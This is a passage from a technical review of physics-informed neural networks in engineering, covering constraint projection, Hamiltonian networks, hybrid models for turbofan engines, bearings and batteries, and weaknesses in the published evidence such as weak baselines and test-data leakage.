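Many balances in a reactor are nonlinear, and there is usually no closed formula for projecting a network's output onto them. Mohammadi and colleagues divide the range of inputs into regions, approximate the equation by a linear one in each region, and project the output onto that linear equation. The output satisfies the approximation exactly but the real equation only approximately. In their tests on a stirred-tank reactor, violations were much smaller than an ordinary network's, but not zero. Other methods linearise and project repeatedly until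 the violation falls below a tolerance or the software reaches a maximum number of steps, so their guarantee depends on convergence.

### Why a consistent answer can be wrong

Suppose 10 kg/s of water enters the junction, with 7 kg/s flowing into the first branch and 3 kg/s into the second. A model that predicts 3 and 7 instead still conserves mass, so a projection layer leaves its prediction unchanged, although both flows are wrong by 4 kg/s. If the second branch cools a reactor, an operator relying on the model would think the branch carries more than twice as much coolant as it does.

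One equation cannot determine two flows. Enforcing their known total corrects errors in their sum but not in their difference. If the true flows are 7 and 3, a raw prediction of 8 and 4 is corrected to the true values. A raw prediction of 7 and 5 becomes 6 and 4, which halves the total squared error from 4 to 2 but introduces an error in the first flow. In general, $m$ independent equations on $n$ outputs leave $n-m$ independent directions in which the outputs can be wrong. A physically consistent prediction satisfies the stated law but may not match what happens in the plant. If the law holds, the correct prediction is only one of many consistent ones.

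To test a road, engineers drop a weight on it, measure how far the surface bends at several distances and infer the stiffness of each layer underneath. For this problem, Choi, Moon and Ryu (2026), in *Differentiable FEM versus PINN for pavement layer inverse analysis*, built a PINN that calculated vertical displacement by multiplying the network's output by the height above a rigid base, so the displacement at the base was always zero. The PINN met this and its other displacement boundary conditions exactly, but it failed to recover the stiffnesses, which jump sharply from layer to layer. A conventional finite-element solver, rewritten so that software could differentiate through it, solved the equilibrium equations at every step and recovered the stiffnesses more accurately. The measurements were synthetic, so the comparison of the two methods does not test whether the equations describe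 a real road.

### Monotonic and bounded outputs

Some physical knowledge is an inequality. A valve opening lies between 0 and 100 percent, and a fatigue crack does not shrink. To keep an output between a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$, designers pass the network's last value $z$ through a squashing function:

$$\hat y=\ell+\frac{u-\ell}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fraction is always between 0 and $u-\ell$, so the output cannot leave the range.

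For a monotonic output, the designer can restrict the weights. With one hidden layer and an input $t$, such as hours of use,

$$f(t)=\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_jt+c_j),\qquad f'(t)=\sum_j v_jw_j\,\sigma'(w_jt+c_j)$$

If the activation function $\sigma$ never decreases and all the weights $v_j$ and $w_j$ are zero or positive, the slope $f'$ cannot be negative. To keep the weights from being negative, training can adjust unrestricted numbers and use their squares as the weights. These constraints guarantee the direction of change at every input but do not set its rate.

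Bounds are often too loose to improve accuracy. Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025), in *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, tested a network that represents each voltage in a power grid as a complex number, which confines its angle to between −180° and 180°. A prediction can be wrong by 100° and still fall within this bound. They trained the network on nine grids and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been the test grid, with five random seeds. Its median angle error was 0.08° on known grids and 0.80° on unseen ones. On unseen grids, its angle error was 0.20° lower than that of a similar real-valued network, with no detectable gain in voltage magnitude. The two networks also differed in their internal arithmetic and training loss, so the bound may not explain any of the improvement in angle.

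Monotonic rules apply to almost anything that wears out. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* and found that these rules transfer easily between kinds of equipment but constrain a model only weakly. A forecast can also satisfy the rule at every step and still be unrealistic over the long run. Their example is the "knee" at which a battery begins to age much faster. Suppose that a model forecasts a loss of 0.02 percentage points of capacity per charging cycle. After 600 cycles the battery is at 88 percent, and the model predicts another 400 cycles before it reaches 80 percent. If the knee comes at that moment and the loss rises to 0.1 points per cycle, only 80 cycles remain, so the model has overestimated the remaining life fivefold with a forecast that satisfies the rule at every step.

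Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* that a rule requiring wear to keep increasing may be too simple. When a crew replaces a worn seal, a pump's wear drops at once, and a strictly increasing model cannot represent that drop.

### A test on power dispatch

*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (Zhu, Xu and Sun, 2026) compares soft and hard constraints in neural networks that set the output of solar units in a local power grid. The goal is to waste little energy while keeping voltages and currents within limits. A plain network learned from optimal settings computed by a conventional solver. A second was trained with an added penalty for exceeding the limits. Two further versions corrected settings that broke a limit, one by using a solver to find the nearest permitted settings and the other by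 a faster method. The 7,000 cases varied the grid's conditions by up to 25 percent, and 1,000 of them were used for testing. In the table, a bus is a connection point in the grid.

| Grid | Method | Cases within all limits | Gap to the optimum | Time for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | Plain network | 47.7% | 0.08% | – |
| 33 buses | Penalty | 87.2% | 1.71% | – |
| 33 buses | Nearest-point projection | 100% | 1.89% | 0.089 s |
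| 33 buses | Faster projection | 100% | 1.95% | 0.003 s |
| 129 buses | Plain network | 8.8% | 0.43% | – |
| 129 buses | Penalty | 69.4% | 3.19% | – |
| 129 buses | Nearest-point projection | 100% | 3.37% | 0.159 s |
| 129 buses | Faster projection | 100% | 3.72% | 0.007 s |

The plain network came closest to the optimum but broke the limits most often, probably because the best setting often lies at a limit, where a tiny error is enough to cross it. The nearest-point projection acts on the penalised network's own outputs, so comparing results with and without it is an ablation. The projection removed every violation and widened the gap to the optimum by about 0.2 percentage points. That increase may be larger elsewhere. According to *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026), the loss of optimality is less well understood when the correction changes the network's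 output a lot.

The faster method uses a linear rule to compute a safe setting from the loads and the available sunlight. It then moves the network's answer in a straight line towards that setting, repeatedly halving the interval until the answer is just inside the limits. Zhu and colleagues prove that the rule gives a safe setting for all conditions within a range fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover loads outside that range, and it assumes the line resistances are known exactly.

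### Networks that learn an energy function

A Hamiltonian network builds in conservation of energy without anybody writing down the formula for the energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) introduced it in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. The network takes positions $q$ and momenta $p$ and outputs a single number $\hat H(q,p)$, which plays the part of the energy. Automatic differentiation then gives the motion through Hamilton's equations:

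$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}$$

Training compares these rates with the observed ones. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt}=\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}=0$$

so $\hat H$ stays constant along any predicted motion, apart from the error of the numerical method that computes the motion step by step. The guarantee covers the learned function $\hat H$ only. The true energy $H$ may still drift, because training matches the slopes of the two functions, and small errors in slope can add up to a large difference in value.

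Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, asked which built-in assumption produces the benefit. They used simulated pendulums with several links or springs, five random seeds and predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences, and took the assumptions one at a time:

- *Energy conservation.* For a given error in the predicted motion, Hamiltonian networks violated true energy conservation about as much as ordinary networks that predict rates of change. In both, the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time.
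- *Symplectic structure.* Hamiltonian motion preserves volumes in the space of positions and momenta. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking this rule brought no consistent improvement, even when the violation became very small.
- *Second-order structure.* The rate of change of position is velocity, so a network needs to learn only the acceleration. Giving an ordinary network this one fact closed most of the gap.

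A gap remained for pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than the formulas for the accelerations and so is easier to learn.

A later test complicates this result. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary network of nearly equal size on the same frictionless pendulum, and computed the motion with the same numerical method for both. After about 16 swings, ten times the length of the training sequences, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was 42 times smaller and its mean squared error in the motion was 15.8 times smaller. At the length of the training sequences, the two networks had almost equal errors in the motion, but the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was already 4.6 times smaller. That does not fit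 Gruver and colleagues' first finding.

The simplicity of a single pendulum probably explains the difference. It has one position and one momentum, so a constant $\hat H$ confines the prediction to a closed curve, and the true energy $H$ can only vary within a fixed band. With several links, the prediction can move across a large surface on which $\hat H$ is constant and $H$ is not. Neither of Kemunto and colleagues' networks had second-order structure, so that structure cannot account for the gain. Kemunto and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary network with second-order structure would have done as well.

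### When the conservation law does not hold

A Hamiltonian network cannot represent energy lost to friction, which changes the true energy at the rate $-cv^2$ for friction of strength $c$ and velocity $v$. Greydanus and colleagues saw this error with measurements from a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy while the network's prediction roughly conserved it. They call this a fundamental limitation and say that friction needs a separate model. The error is easy to overlook at first. A pendulum that loses 1 percent of its energy per swing still has 90 percent after ten swings but only 37 percent after a hundred, while the network still predicts 100 percent.

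When Gruver and colleagues added drag to their pendulums, the Hamiltonian network fitted the data poorly. An ordinary network with second-order structure performed nearly as well as a Hamiltonian network with an added friction term, and it used far fewer parameters. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on all the simulated walking and hopping robots tested, whose feet strike the ground and whose motors add energy. Second-order structure helped there too, since it holds with or without friction.

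A leak also invalidates a mass balance that omits it. Suppose the junction receives 10 kg/s, loses 1 kg/s through a crack, and sends 6.5 and 2.5 kg/s through its two outlets. If the network predicts these outlet flows correctly, the projection layer changes them to 7 and 3 kg/s. This makes the prediction wrong and removes the 1 kg/s discrepancy that would have revealed the leak. Recording the size of every correction preserves this evidence. Designers could also add the leak as a third unknown flow, but the equation would then restrict the two outlet flows much less.

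Natural systems are rarely closed. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) notes that runoff and river discharge should balance over long periods only if no water seeps into deeper ground or evaporates. Over nine years, its recurrent network conserved water about as well as the observations and a physical model did.

### Constraints with no feasible answer

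A faulty sensor can make the constraints contradict each other. If two meters on the same inlet read 10 and 12 kg/s, no pair of outlet flows can add up to both. Because the two equations have the same left-hand side, $AA^\top$ has no inverse and the projection formula fails. A common numerical substitute, the pseudoinverse, returns flows that add up to 11, which satisfies neither equation. A reading can also conflict with flow limits. If each outlet can carry at most 4 kg/s, no permitted pair of flows can match an inlet meter stuck at 10.

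The software can detect a contradiction. But if there is only one meter and it wrongly reads 12, the layer returns flows that add up to 12, so the balance closes and the error doesn't show.

Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which constraints the software may violate. *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026) treats the limits of the controlled devices as hard constraints and penalizes excessive voltages and currents. If an overvoltage is unavoidable, the penalty rises, but the software still returns an answer. A separate solver enforces the laws of power flow, but only if it converges.

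### Computing cost

Projection takes negligible computing time for a few linear equations, but for a power grid it can take many times as long as running the network. In Zhu and colleagues' test on a 33-bus grid, the network took 0.0011 seconds and the nearest-point projection took about 80 times as long. Their faster method still took three times as long as the network, and six times as long on the larger grid. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reports that a projection using all 372 limits on line flows needed more than 100 iterations to satisfy them. Using only the limits close to being exceeded, about 21 on average in one setting, substantially reduced the number of iterations.

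Braun and colleagues found only one study that reported the number of arithmetic operations for all the models it compared. A controller with a fixed deadline has to finish in time even in the slowest case, so average computation times are not enough. Zhu and colleagues found that the solver-based projection took widely varying times from case to case, while the time for their own method stayed low and stable.

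## Physical models joined to learned ones

Engineers often already have a working physical model of a machine, such as the thermodynamic model used to design an engine. A hybrid model keeps this model and joins a separate learned model to it, in series or in parallel. Engineers can also fit the physical model's own parameters, such as an efficiency or a stiffness, to data.

### How the models exchange data

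Suppose an operator wants to predict the remaining life of a pump. There are three ways to build a hybrid, and a related method uses the physical model only during training:

- *Series, physical model first.* The physical model uses the sensor readings to estimate something that no sensor measures, such as internal leakage. A network takes this estimate and the readings and makes the final prediction.
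- *Series, learned model first.* A network estimates a quantity that the physical model needs but nobody can calculate well, such as the condition of the lubricant. The physical model makes the final prediction.
- *Parallel.* Both models receive the readings, and the final prediction is the sum of their outputs, $\hat y(x)=f_{\text{phys}}(x)+g(x)$. Engineers train the correction $g$ on the differences between the measurements and the physical model's predictions.
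- *Training on simulated data.* The physical model generates examples beforehand. In operation, the network makes the prediction alone.

Braun and colleagues distinguish the first three from the fourth by whether the physical model has to run in operation. A hybrid needs its physical model for every prediction, whereas a network trained on simulated data no longer needs the simulator. Running the physical model takes computing time, but it lets engineers see how large the learned correction is and treat an unusually large one as a warning.

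When a physical model and a neural network run in sequence, the one that runs last determines which errors can reach the operator. If the physical model runs last, the output always satisfies that model's equations, though a bad input can still make it wrong. If the network runs last, its output can violate those equations unless its designers constrain it.

### A crack-growth example

Paris' law describes how fast a fatigue crack grows under repeated loading:

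$$\frac{da}{dN}=C(\Delta K)^m$$

Here $a$ is the crack size, $N$ is the number of load cycles, and $\Delta K$ is the range of stress intensity at the crack tip, in MPa√m. $\Delta K$ rises with the load and with the square root of the crack size. Engineers find the constants $C$ and $m$ by testing samples of the material.

Suppose the physical model uses $m=3.0$, but the real part follows $m=3.3$ with the same $C$. The real crack then grows $\Delta K^{0.3}$ times as fast as predicted, which is about 2.5 times as fast at $\Delta K=20$. The table lists growth rates for $C=10^{-11}$, converted from metres per cycle to nanometres per cycle.

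| $\Delta K$ | Physical model ($m=3.0$) | Real part ($m=3.3$) | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 197 | 117 |
| 40 | 640 | 1,936 | 1,296 |

Suppose that the training data cover values of $\Delta K$ from 10 to 20 and that a parallel network learns the correction perfectly in that range. Under a constant load, a crack reaches $\Delta K=40$ when it is four times as large as it was at 20. The network's correction there depends on its design. If its units level off for large inputs, the correction may stay near 117, and the hybrid predicts 757 nanometres per cycle, 39 percent of the real rate. If the correction follows a straight line through its values at 10 and 20, the prediction is 970, half the real rate.

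These errors add up over the life of the part. For a central crack in a wide plate under a stress range of 100 MPa, growth from $\Delta K=20$ to $\Delta K=40$ actually takes about 59,000 cycles. The physical model alone predicts 159,000, and the hybrid with the level correction predicts 99,000. The correction still helps outside its training data, but an inspection scheduled halfway through the hybrid's predicted life would come only about 10,000 cycles before the actual life ends.

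The form of the correction strongly affects how well it extrapolates. If engineers apply it to the logarithm of the growth rate, the required correction is $0.3\ln\Delta K$, which is linear in $\ln\Delta K$, so a simple learned model could extend it correctly. A network could instead estimate $m$, and engineers could use Paris' law to calculate the growth rate. An estimate of 3.3 would then give the right rate at $\Delta K=40$ as well.

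But estimating $m$ requires measurements over a range of $\Delta K$. If all the measurements come from near $\Delta K=20$, multiplying $C$ by 2.46 fits them as well as raising $m$ by 0.3. If $m$ was the parameter that needed correcting, a model that adjusts $C$ instead predicts a growth rate 19 percent too low at $\Delta K=40$. Paris' law also underestimates crack growth shortly before the part breaks, even with the correct $m$.

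### Turbofan engines: the network predicts last

Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics*, put the physical model first. Their hybrid predicts how many flights a turbofan engine has left before it fails, in three steps:

1. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimates with each new measurement, adjusts a model of the engine until it reproduces the sensor readings. It changes three health parameters, which describe the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine and the efficiency and flow of the low-pressure turbine.
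2. The adjusted model calculates 11 quantities that the sensors do not measure, such as how close a compressor is to stalling.
3. A network receives the original readings and all of the model's estimates, and predicts the remaining flights.

The data came from nine simulated engines, which the CMAPSS simulator ran to failure under flight conditions recorded on real aircraft. Six engines were used for training and three for testing. Two of the test engines flew shorter and lower flights than the others. Arias Chao and colleagues compared each hybrid with the same type of network trained on sensor readings alone, and tuned the network's design for the sensor-only version. The table gives root-mean-square errors, measured in flights and averaged over five runs.

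| Type of network | Sensors only | Hybrid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 7.89 | 4.22 | 47% |
| Recurrent | 5.02 | 4.40 | 12% |
| Convolutional | 4.95 | 4.14 | 16% |

The largest reduction owes much to a weak baseline. The feed-forward network uses readings from one moment at a time, while the other two networks use 500 seconds of readings and do much better even without any physics. The convolutional hybrid still gave a usable warning earlier than its sensor-only version. On average, its error stayed below five flights starting 37 flights before failure, compared with 16 for the sensor-only version.

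In an ablation, adding the model's smoothed sensor values reduced the convolutional network's error only from 4.95 to 4.90. The unmeasured quantities brought it down to 4.61, and the health parameters to 4.14. This test used the simulator's exact values instead of the Kalman filter's estimates, so it shows how useful the quantities are when the calibration is perfect.

The hybrid also needed less data. With only three training engines, the hybrid's error rose from 4.14 to 4.22, while the sensor-only network's error rose from 4.95 to 5.97. However, the three remaining engines had failed in the same way as the test engines, so the smaller training set kept the most relevant examples.

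Arias Chao and colleagues then deliberately distorted the health parameters. With a 50 percent bias in either direction, the hybrid's error was 4.66 or 4.77, still below the sensor-only network's 4.95. They also used a NASA score that is closer to a safety measure because it penalises overestimates of remaining life more heavily than underestimates. On that score, where lower is better, one of the two biased versions did slightly worse than the sensor-only network, at 0.59 against 0.56.

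The test favoured the physical model. CMAPSS produced both the engines' histories and the data for a fast network that replaced the engine model during calibration, so three health parameters could account for nearly all the differences between the model and the engines. With a real engine, some of the mismatch comes from physics that the model leaves out, and the calibration may attribute that mismatch to wear. Arias Chao and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the hybrid to still work if the model leaves out the same physics for the training engines.

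The final network also remains opaque. A drop in turbine efficiency has a clear physical meaning, but the network learns the relation between efficiency and remaining life from data. Unless that relation is constrained to be monotonic, the network could predict a longer life as efficiency falls. Arias Chao and colleagues do not expect accurate predictions for types of failure missing from the training data, such as those related to vibration or oil. An engine losing oil could still have healthy turbines, so the network could predict a long remaining life for it.

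On a second simulated dataset, with 259 test engines, the convolutional network's error fell from 19.5 to 16.0. More than half of that reduction came from unmeasured quantities that the simulator had already written into the dataset. Earlier researchers had treated these as ordinary sensor readings, so some published results for "data-driven" models on this benchmark relied on physics.

### Wind turbine bearings: the formula predicts last

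Yucesan and Viana (2020), in *A Physics-informed Neural Network for Wind Turbine Main Bearing Fatigue*, used the opposite order. Despite the title, their network has no penalty for violating a differential equation. It supplies one missing quantity to a standard formula for the life of a bearing:

$$L=a_1\,a_{\text{SKF}}\left(\frac{C}{P}\right)^{10/3}$$

$L$ is the life in millions of revolutions, $C$ is now the bearing's load rating, and $P$ is the load on it. The factor $a_1$ sets the required reliability, and $a_{\text{SKF}}$ allows for lubrication and contamination. In each time step the bearing uses up a fraction of its life equal to the revolutions in that step divided by $L$. When the fractions add up to 1, the formula predicts failure.

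The factor $a_{\text{SKF}}$ is hard to determine because it depends on the state of the grease, which no physical model predicts well in the field. Yucesan and Viana therefore trained a network to estimate how much the grease deteriorates in each ten-minute interval, given the wind speed, the bearing temperature and the grease's current condition.

The data came from seven years of weather records for Clayton, New Mexico. Each half-year was treated as a separate turbine, with ten turbines used for training and four for validation. A grease manufacturer's formula generated one simulated laboratory result per turbine per month, which gave 60 results for training a network with 1,251 parameters.

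Training from random starting values failed every time. Yucesan and Viana avoided this by first training the network to reproduce a simple sloping plane that reflected engineering judgement, for example that grease deteriorates faster when hot. Of the ten planes they tried, four led to very good results, three to fair ones and three to poor ones. For bearings with a life of about 16 years, the best models predicted failure a few months too early.

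This is good evidence that a network can learn a missing quantity from a few indirect measurements, though training can fail from a poor starting point. It does not show whether the bearing formula is accurate, because Yucesan and Viana used the same formula to calculate the "actual" failure date. They also did not compare the hybrid with a network without physics. They argue, plausibly, that such a network would probably be inaccurate because operators rarely measure bearing damage and usually know only when a bearing failed.

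Because the formula is applied last, an error in the load matters as much as an error in the estimated grease condition. The formula has an exponent of 10/3, so if the real load is 10 percent above the assumed one, it overestimates the bearing's life by 37 percent, however good the network is. The predicted damage would still rise steadily, so the shape of the damage curve would not reveal the error.

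*A Hybrid Model for Wind Turbine Main Bearing Fatigue* notes that getting the grease data is also a practical obstacle. For gearbox bearings, De Florio, Appleby and colleagues instead add a crack-growth equation to the training loss as a soft constraint. This approach requires some measurements of the damage itself.

### Learned corrections for batteries

*Battery Discharge Modeling for Electric Vehicles* (2026) adds a learned correction to a physical simulation of the battery during a trip. On 225 trips held out from training, the correction reduced the mean error from 2.1 percent to 0.8 percent. Errors fell most, by 65 percent, for aggressive driving, because the physical model uses averaged speeds and misses much of the acceleration and braking. The correction took 1.2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 124 milliseconds for the simulation.

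The correction takes the physical model's prediction as one of its inputs, so this hybrid combines the series and parallel forms. In an ablation, removing that input doubled the error to 1.6 percent, while removing the inputs that describe the battery's state raised it only to 1.0 percent. The correction therefore depends heavily on the physical model's prediction. The ablation changes only the correction's inputs, so it does not show how well a network would do without a physical model.

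A correction can also act inside the physical model. *Residual-Corrected Equivalent-Circuit Model with Universal Differential Equations for Robust Battery Voltage Prediction* (2026) represents a battery as a simple electrical circuit:

$$V=V_{\text{oc}}-IR_0-V_1,\qquad \frac{dV_1}{dt}=\frac{I}{C_1}-\frac{V_1}{R_1C_1}+f_\theta$$

$V_{\text{oc}}$ is the battery's voltage at rest, $I$ is the current, and $R_0$ is the battery's immediate resistance. $V_1$ is a further voltage drop that builds up slowly under load, at a speed set by $R_1$ and $C_1$. The network supplies only $f_\theta$, a correction to the rate at which $V_1$ changes. The hybrid model kept its advantage in every test setting, including operating conditions that differed from training.

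The circuit equation suggests one reason this arrangement may be more robust. If $f_\theta$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and $V_1$ starts correct, the term $-V_1/(R_1C_1)$ keeps the error in $V_1$ below $R_1C_1\varepsilon$. For a time constant $R_1C_1$ of 30 seconds and an $\varepsilon$ of one millivolt per second, the error in $V_1$ stays below 30 millivolts, even after hours of driving. The equation does not limit $\varepsilon$ itself, which may be large outside the training data.

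### Training on simulated data

A simulator can produce data on faults that seldom occur in real machines. In a study that Braun and colleagues review, Dong and colleagues simulated the vibrations of damaged bearings, trained a network on them, and then adjusted it with a small number of real measurements. The network diagnosed real faults better than several conventional methods, whether or not those methods also used the simulated data. Braun and colleagues found ten studies that used simulated data to diagnose faults, but none that used it to detect whether a fault was present.

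The main risk is that the simulated machine differs from the real one. A bearing's resonant frequencies rise with the square root of its stiffness, so a simulation that is 20 percent too stiff places a 3,000-hertz resonance at about 3,290 hertz. A network trained on that simulation may associate the fault with the wrong frequency. Qin and colleagues, whose work is also covered in Braun and colleagues' review, reduced this problem by estimating stiffness and damping from real vibrations before simulating the faults.

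Fink and colleagues warn of negative transfer, in which adding simulated data makes a network perform worse. To detect this, engineers need records from real machines with the fault, but they usually turned to simulation because such records are scarce.

A high accuracy figure can also mean only that a network matches its simulator. Song, Faes and Tao, in *Generative data-physics fusion for hierarchical reliability assessment*, trained networks on a small number of simulations of the blades and disc in an aircraft engine's compressor. The networks estimated the assembly's reliability with an accuracy above 97 percent, 138 to 168 times faster than repeated simulation with random inputs. The accuracy figure measures agreement with those repeated simulations, so if the simulations underestimate the stress on a blade, the networks will too.

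### When the equipment ages

A physical model that is accurate for a new machine becomes less accurate as the machine ages. Suppose a battery cell's resistance rises from 2 to 3 milliohms over several years. At 100 amperes, a model that still uses the old value predicts a voltage 0.1 volts too high. A correction trained on data from the new cell will probably not remove this error, because the error was absent from that data.

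Updating only one of the two models can create a new error. Engineers might retrain the correction on the aged cell so that it subtracts the missing 0.1 volts. If someone later enters the new resistance into the physical model, the correction still subtracts the 0.1 volts, and the hybrid predicts too low a voltage. Engineers therefore need to update and test the two models together, and keep test data out of the calibration.

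Continuous calibration, as in the turbofan hybrid, can follow ageing without retraining the network, but it may also register sensor drift as wear. Arias Chao and colleagues expect calibration to expose a faulty sensor, because its readings will disagree with the others. This is reasonable when 16 sensor readings determine three health parameters, since no setting of the three can reproduce an arbitrary error in one reading. This reasoning fails if the sensor error resembles wear. Engineers can look for such cases by recording the health parameters over time. A turbine does not regain efficiency without maintenance, so an apparent recovery between two flights points to a fault in a sensor or in the model.

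## How well the reported gains from physics hold up

The turbofan and bearing studies each tested one design on one kind of machine. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies of equipment diagnosis and prognosis, and looked at whether such gains recur and how well researchers have tested them. Studies report better predictions than those of conventional models, wherever the physics enters the modelling. Braun and colleagues conclude that the benefits are already tangible, but that several other claimed advantages lack sufficient evidence.

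### Six claimed benefits

Of the reported gains, higher accuracy has the broadest support. Studies report it in detecting faults, finding their causes, assessing a machine's present condition and forecasting its future condition. But the comparisons behind these gains are often weak. Only a minority of studies include a clear ablation. Most compare their model with a simple standard one, such as a random forest or a basic recurrent network, even when their own is far more complex. Few compare it with the best current methods. Five studies add physics in more than one way, but none measures what each addition contributes.

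Generalisation means keeping that accuracy when conditions change. Researchers usually test it by moving a model to another dataset or by varying load, speed or temperature. In most cases the new conditions still lie within the range of the training data. For example, a model trained on a motor at 1,000 and 2,000 revolutions per minute only has to interpolate when tested at 1,500, while a test at 3,000 would be out of distribution. Braun and colleagues found that studies almost never target out-of-distribution performance, so the claim that physics improves it, which matters most for safety, remains largely unsubstantiated. Studies that add simulated training data have a further problem, because they train the physics-informed model on more conditions than the model it is compared with.

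The evidence on robustness is inconclusive, mainly because researchers use the word for different things. Some add noise to the sensor readings. Others check whether errors stay similar across battery chemistries, or whether the model avoids false alarms. The study of false alarms used a single turbine with one documented fault.

The evidence for data efficiency is better, although few studies set out to test it. Researchers test it by shrinking the training set, or shortening the history that the model receives, and measuring how fast accuracy falls. Physics-informed models mostly lose little accuracy. But the studies rarely report all the data they use, including simulated records and the measurements used to calibrate the physical model. A network that needs only 50 records from real pumps is less data-efficient than it looks if engineers measured 200 other pumps to calibrate the simulator.

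Interpretability has the weakest support of the six reported gains. Some researchers claim it only because their model contains physics. Others plot the network's internal representations and show that different faults form separate clusters, but the clusters do not explain how the network arrives at a prediction. In one exception, a network's internal representations lined up with the known vibration frequencies of particular faults.

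Claims of physical consistency are common, but the term has no agreed meaning. It can mean that a model obeys a conservation law, that predicted wear never reverses, or that an internal variable such as a battery's charge stays between 0 and 100 percent. None of these has a common metric. Most constraints also cover only part of the physics. A model can satisfy a simple wear law while the part fails from corrosion, which the law leaves out.

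None of the 212 studies connects a gain in accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs, and greater accuracy does not necessarily lead to either. Suppose an airline can remove an engine only at a check every 50 flights. If an engine has 30 flights left at a check, it must come off, and predictions of 31 and 35 both lead to that decision. If the engine has 48 flights left, a prediction of 52 leaves it on the wing, and it fails before the next check. An average error over all engines does not show that the five-flight error in the first case is harmless while the four-flight error in the second is dangerous.

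About half of the studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings. Apart from these, only cutting tools, pumps, turbofan engines and metal specimens appear in five or more studies. Braun and colleagues attribute this focus to the number of public datasets and the well-developed physical models for batteries and bearings. Of 98 public datasets on deteriorating equipment, 15 cover batteries and 15 cover bearings, while most other kinds of equipment have one or two. The evidence therefore comes largely from equipment for which physics-informed methods should work best. All three parallel hybrids in the review, for example, were for lithium-ion batteries. The evidence may not apply to equipment whose wear is poorly understood.

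### Calibrating a physical law on the test data

A physics-informed model can also gain an unfair advantage before training starts. Someone has to fit the constants in its physical laws to data. If those data include the test cases, the laws give the model information about the test answers that a purely data-driven model lacks.

Three measurements of crack growth are enough to show the effect. Suppose the growth rate is 20 nanometres per cycle at a stress intensity range $\Delta K$ of 10, 197 at 20 and 4,000 at 40. The last value is high because the part is close to breaking. Researchers fit two models to the first two measurements and test them on the third. The data-driven model extends a straight line through the training points. The physical model is Paris' law, $C(\Delta K)^m$, fitted to the logarithms of the rates.

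| Model | Predicted rate at $\Delta K=40$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no physics | 551 | −86% |
| Paris' law fitted to the two training points | 1,940 | −51% |
| Paris' law fitted to all three points | 3,550 | −11% |

Physics helps even when the test point is left out of the fit, because Paris' law matches the shape of crack growth better than a straight line does. But most of the apparent success in the last row comes from including the test point, which raised $m$ from 3.3 to 3.8 and brought the curve closer to it. On a new part, nobody could make that adjustment before the crack had grown.

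Braun and colleagues found this kind of leakage in a study by Abiria and colleagues, who fitted the constants of two fatigue laws to their complete dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Any method that calibrates a physical model is open to the same mistake. Engineers can prevent it by setting the test machines aside before they fit anything, including the constants of the physical model.

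### Weak baselines in a neighbouring field

Weak comparisons are also common in research on solving equations with machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for all papers that compared the speed of machine learning and conventional solvers on equations related to fluid flow. They left out PINNs because conventional solvers were already known to beat them at this task. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the conventional solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

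McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 claims compared speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed, and whether it compared against an efficient conventional method for the problem. Sixty of the 76 papers failed at least one of these tests, 14 passed both, and two were doubtful.

The first rule matters because any solver can trade accuracy for speed. In a simulation of a two-dimensional flow, halving the number of grid points in each direction and doubling the time step cuts the computation about eightfold. Doing this three times makes the solver about 512 times faster. So a network that runs 500 times faster than the fine-grid solver, but is only as accurate as the coarse one, is no better than the coarse solver.

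They also repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it outperformed the learned solver. One of those seven learned solvers was a well-known one by Kochkov and colleagues, who had reported speed-ups of 40 to 80 times. The ten papers were mostly highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, for which very fast conventional methods exist, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The papers that followed both rules tended to report smaller gains, which suggests that weak baselines inflated the larger ones.

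The review measured speed rather than reliability, and many of the networks it covers learned from a solver's output without any physics in their training objective. It is still relevant to equipment diagnosis, because researchers there are equally free to compare their methods with weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom publish negative results. If the same is true of physics-informed diagnosis, agreement among published studies is weaker evidence than one would expect from their number.

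### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasting offers the largest direct test outside the training range, because physical and learned models forecast the same days and both can be checked against the observed weather. A physical model computes the next state of the atmosphere from equations for motion, heat and moisture. Most learned models predict it from patterns in decades of past weather, without using those equations.

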